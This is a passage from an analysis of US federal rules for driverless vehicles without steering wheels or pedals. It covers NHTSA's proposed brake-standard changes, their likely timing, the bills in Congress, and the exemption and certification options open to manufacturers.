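| No. 135, brakes | No foot or hand control | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed on 26 August |
| No. 101, controls and displays; No. 108, lamps; No. 111, mirrors and rear display; No. 126, stability control; Nos. 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | NHTSA has not published the details | Planned; not yet proposed in July 2026 |

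The brake proposal matters most, because the pedal rule is the hardest one for manufacturers to argue doesn't apply to them. The proposal would require vehicles without manual controls to have equipment on board that applies the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on a remote worker's command to stop the car.

The required stopping distances would stay the same, but NHTSA needs a new way to measure them in cars without a brake pedal. Measurement now begins when someone or something presses the pedal. In these cars, it would begin when the computer sends the command to brake. The manufacturer would also specify the braking command used in the test, since the current limits on pedal force would not apply.

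Manufacturers can argue for removing the pedal on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. Sidley explains that a passenger could press it by accident and override the driving system.

The proposal would also require a brake warning light that passengers can see from every seat. NHTSA reasons that passengers need this information to decide whether to use the car. It has asked whether a message in the car or on a phone would work better, which seems likely for people who wouldn't recognize a brake warning light.

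NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or how the car should respond. For now, it plans to handle the issue through its authority over defects. Each manufacturer must therefore decide whether to include a stop button and how it should work, and may learn only after an incident that the agency considers its choice unsafe.

#### When the changes might arrive

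In September 2026, NHTSA hoped to finish its revisions within months, but its record suggests a longer wait. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations, about a year after proposing them, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Its rule on occupant protection in automated vehicles took two years, from March 2020 to March 2022.

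The brake rule would be final in June 2027 if it took one year, or in June 2028, a month before Zoox's exemption expires, if it took two. The rules for lamps and mirrors could take longer because NHTSA had not proposed them by July, although it had listed the lamp revision in its regulatory plan as early as spring 2025.

A final rule may not help manufacturers immediately. NHTSA proposed applying the defrosting and wiper changes to vehicles built from 180 days after the final rule. Even if the agency published that rule on the last day of 2026, it would cover only vehicles built from about the end of June 2027.

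A manufacturer also needs NHTSA to change every standard its car doesn't meet, because a car that fails even one is still illegal to sell. By July 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption and announced plans to change four more. The agency's July list does not mention the eighth, No. 205, which covers glass, although Sidley has reported that all eight are under revision. If NHTSA left the glass standard unchanged, Zoox would have to change its windshield or keep renewing its exemption.

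HOLON would gain less. Its bus is too heavy for brake standard No. 135 and instead falls under No. 105, which is not on the July list, so the best-known proposal would not solve HOLON's brake problem. NHTSA's claim about exemptions is most convincing for fairly conventional light vehicles, such as the Cybercab.

### Standards for the driving itself

If NHTSA finishes the changes to its equipment rules before any federal standard covers how well a car drives itself, a manufacturer could sell rides in a car without pedals and avoid the conditions that Zoox accepted.

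NHTSA plans to fill that gap with its first performance standards for driving systems. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the effort as a response to road mishaps. A2SCEND, the agency's three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, is supposed to produce recommendations and data.

Three years from July 2026, the project would end in July 2029, six months after the date by which NHTSA's administrator expects the first standards. The agency would therefore have to write them before the project ended, presumably from early results. The budget is less than $1.7 million a year, which would not pay for much original testing, so the experts will probably depend heavily on data from companies that already run robotaxis. That adds to the worry that established companies could shape the rules.

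NHTSA could also draw on the global technical regulation on automated driving that a United Nations forum approved, with US support, on 24 June 2026. Covington notes that the regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rule, and that nobody knows how much of it the agency would adopt. A shared standard would spare companies that already work across borders, such as HOLON, a second round of testing.

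Writing the rule may be harder than gathering the data. A federal standard has to be objective, so that different testers reach the same result on the same car. Testers can easily agree on a stopping distance, but it is much harder for them to agree on whether a car reacted sensibly to a police officer's wave. An executive order of January 2025 also requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation, though NHTSA's removal of old equipment rules could help it meet that requirement.

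Companies can't design for these standards yet. The safest preparation is probably to keep detailed records of how their cars behave, since companies will need those records for an exemption or a defect inquiry anyway.

### Bills in Congress

Congress set the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, so NHTSA can't raise it. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had drafted a bill to raise the limit to 90,000 and extend exemptions to five years. The article gives the current term as one year, when it is two or three, so its other details may also be wrong.

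The higher limit probably did not survive. Guthrie introduced the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* on 5 February. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that by June his committee had approved a version with no major provisions on automated vehicles. Covington's summary of the bill mentions a one-year deadline for NHTSA to decide exemption requests, but no higher limit. NHTSA would have met that deadline for Zoox's petition with about three weeks to spare, but missed it for HOLON's by more than a year.

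The SELF DRIVE Act would go further and let developers remove manual controls. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) called it potentially the first federal law dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety. Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, sponsored it in January. In February it advanced 12 to 11. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to reach an agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). One dispute was over how far the bill would limit states' powers.

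By mid-June the parties on the committee still had not reached an agreement. The committee's leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger transportation package, and the Senate's Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill. The package already had rules for automated trucks and buses, which another House committee had approved 62 to 2. Peters and colleagues saw that as real progress, but those rules do not cover robotaxis.

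Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, so a manufacturer would be unwise to plan a factory around a limit of 90,000.

### Choosing a route

A manufacturer that wants to sell driverless rides can petition, certify the car itself, wait for the new rules or keep the steering wheel. The table compares these choices under the law as of early December 2026. State permits can add time to any of them.

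| Choice | Federal wait | Main cost | Number of vehicles | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Eleven months for Zoox; perhaps six with a complete application | Preparing the evidence, then meeting the conditions | 2,500 a year for two years, with renewal possible | Low, if the company follows the conditions |
| Self-certify without controls | None | Little at first, but possibly a redesign or recall later | No limit | High until the standards change |
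| Wait for the new rules | Probably until mid-2027 at the earliest | Lost fares and experience | No limit | Low |
| Keep the controls | None | About $995 per vehicle on NHTSA's estimate, plus cabin space | No limit | Low |

The limit on vehicle numbers can cost more than the petition itself, because a company has to pay for a factory and tooling for a new vehicle however few it makes. If these cost a hypothetical $500 million, the company would spend $100,000 on them for each of the 5,000 vehicles that a two-year exemption allows. If the limit were 90,000 a year, it could make 180,000 vehicles in two years, and the cost would fall to less than $2,800 each.

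A petition therefore suits a company that expects to start small and can afford to lose money on its first few thousand vehicles. Amazon can cover those losses for Zoox. A small independent startup might do better applying on the ground of economic hardship, which avoids the 2,500-vehicle limit. But the startup would have to show a good-faith attempt to comply, which could be awkward if it never intended to fit a pedal. The guidance does let an applicant name more than one ground.

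Self-certification is the fastest option for a car without controls, but it may turn out worse than Tesla's experience so far suggests. Tesla has kept its Cybercabs on the road during NHTSA's inquiry, but it can afford a long legal dispute and has Model Ys to fall back on. A startup whose only product was an illegal car might not survive a recall. It would also be harder for a startup than for Tesla to claim that it had honestly misunderstood the pedal rule, because NHTSA has now repeated its view of the rule in both the Zoox and Cybercab cases.

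Waiting has become more attractive since NHTSA proposed the changes. A company that petitioned in January 2027 and waited as long as Zoox did would get its answer that December. By then the new rules might have made the exemption pointless, or they might still be a year away. Petitioning is still worthwhile for a company whose vehicle is almost ready, because it protects against a delay in the rules and the evidence would also be useful for certifying the car later. A company still at the design stage can skip the petition and wait for the new rules.

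While they wait, established carmakers can use the exception for testing, and newer companies can ask for a demonstration exemption. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, promised applicants "speedy review" under that program, Just Auto reported. They can't charge fares, but they can build the driving record that HOLON seems to have lacked.

Keeping the controls is still the sensible way for most companies to begin, as it was for Waymo. They can remove the controls from a later model, once the rules permit it and they know whether passengers will pay for the extra space.
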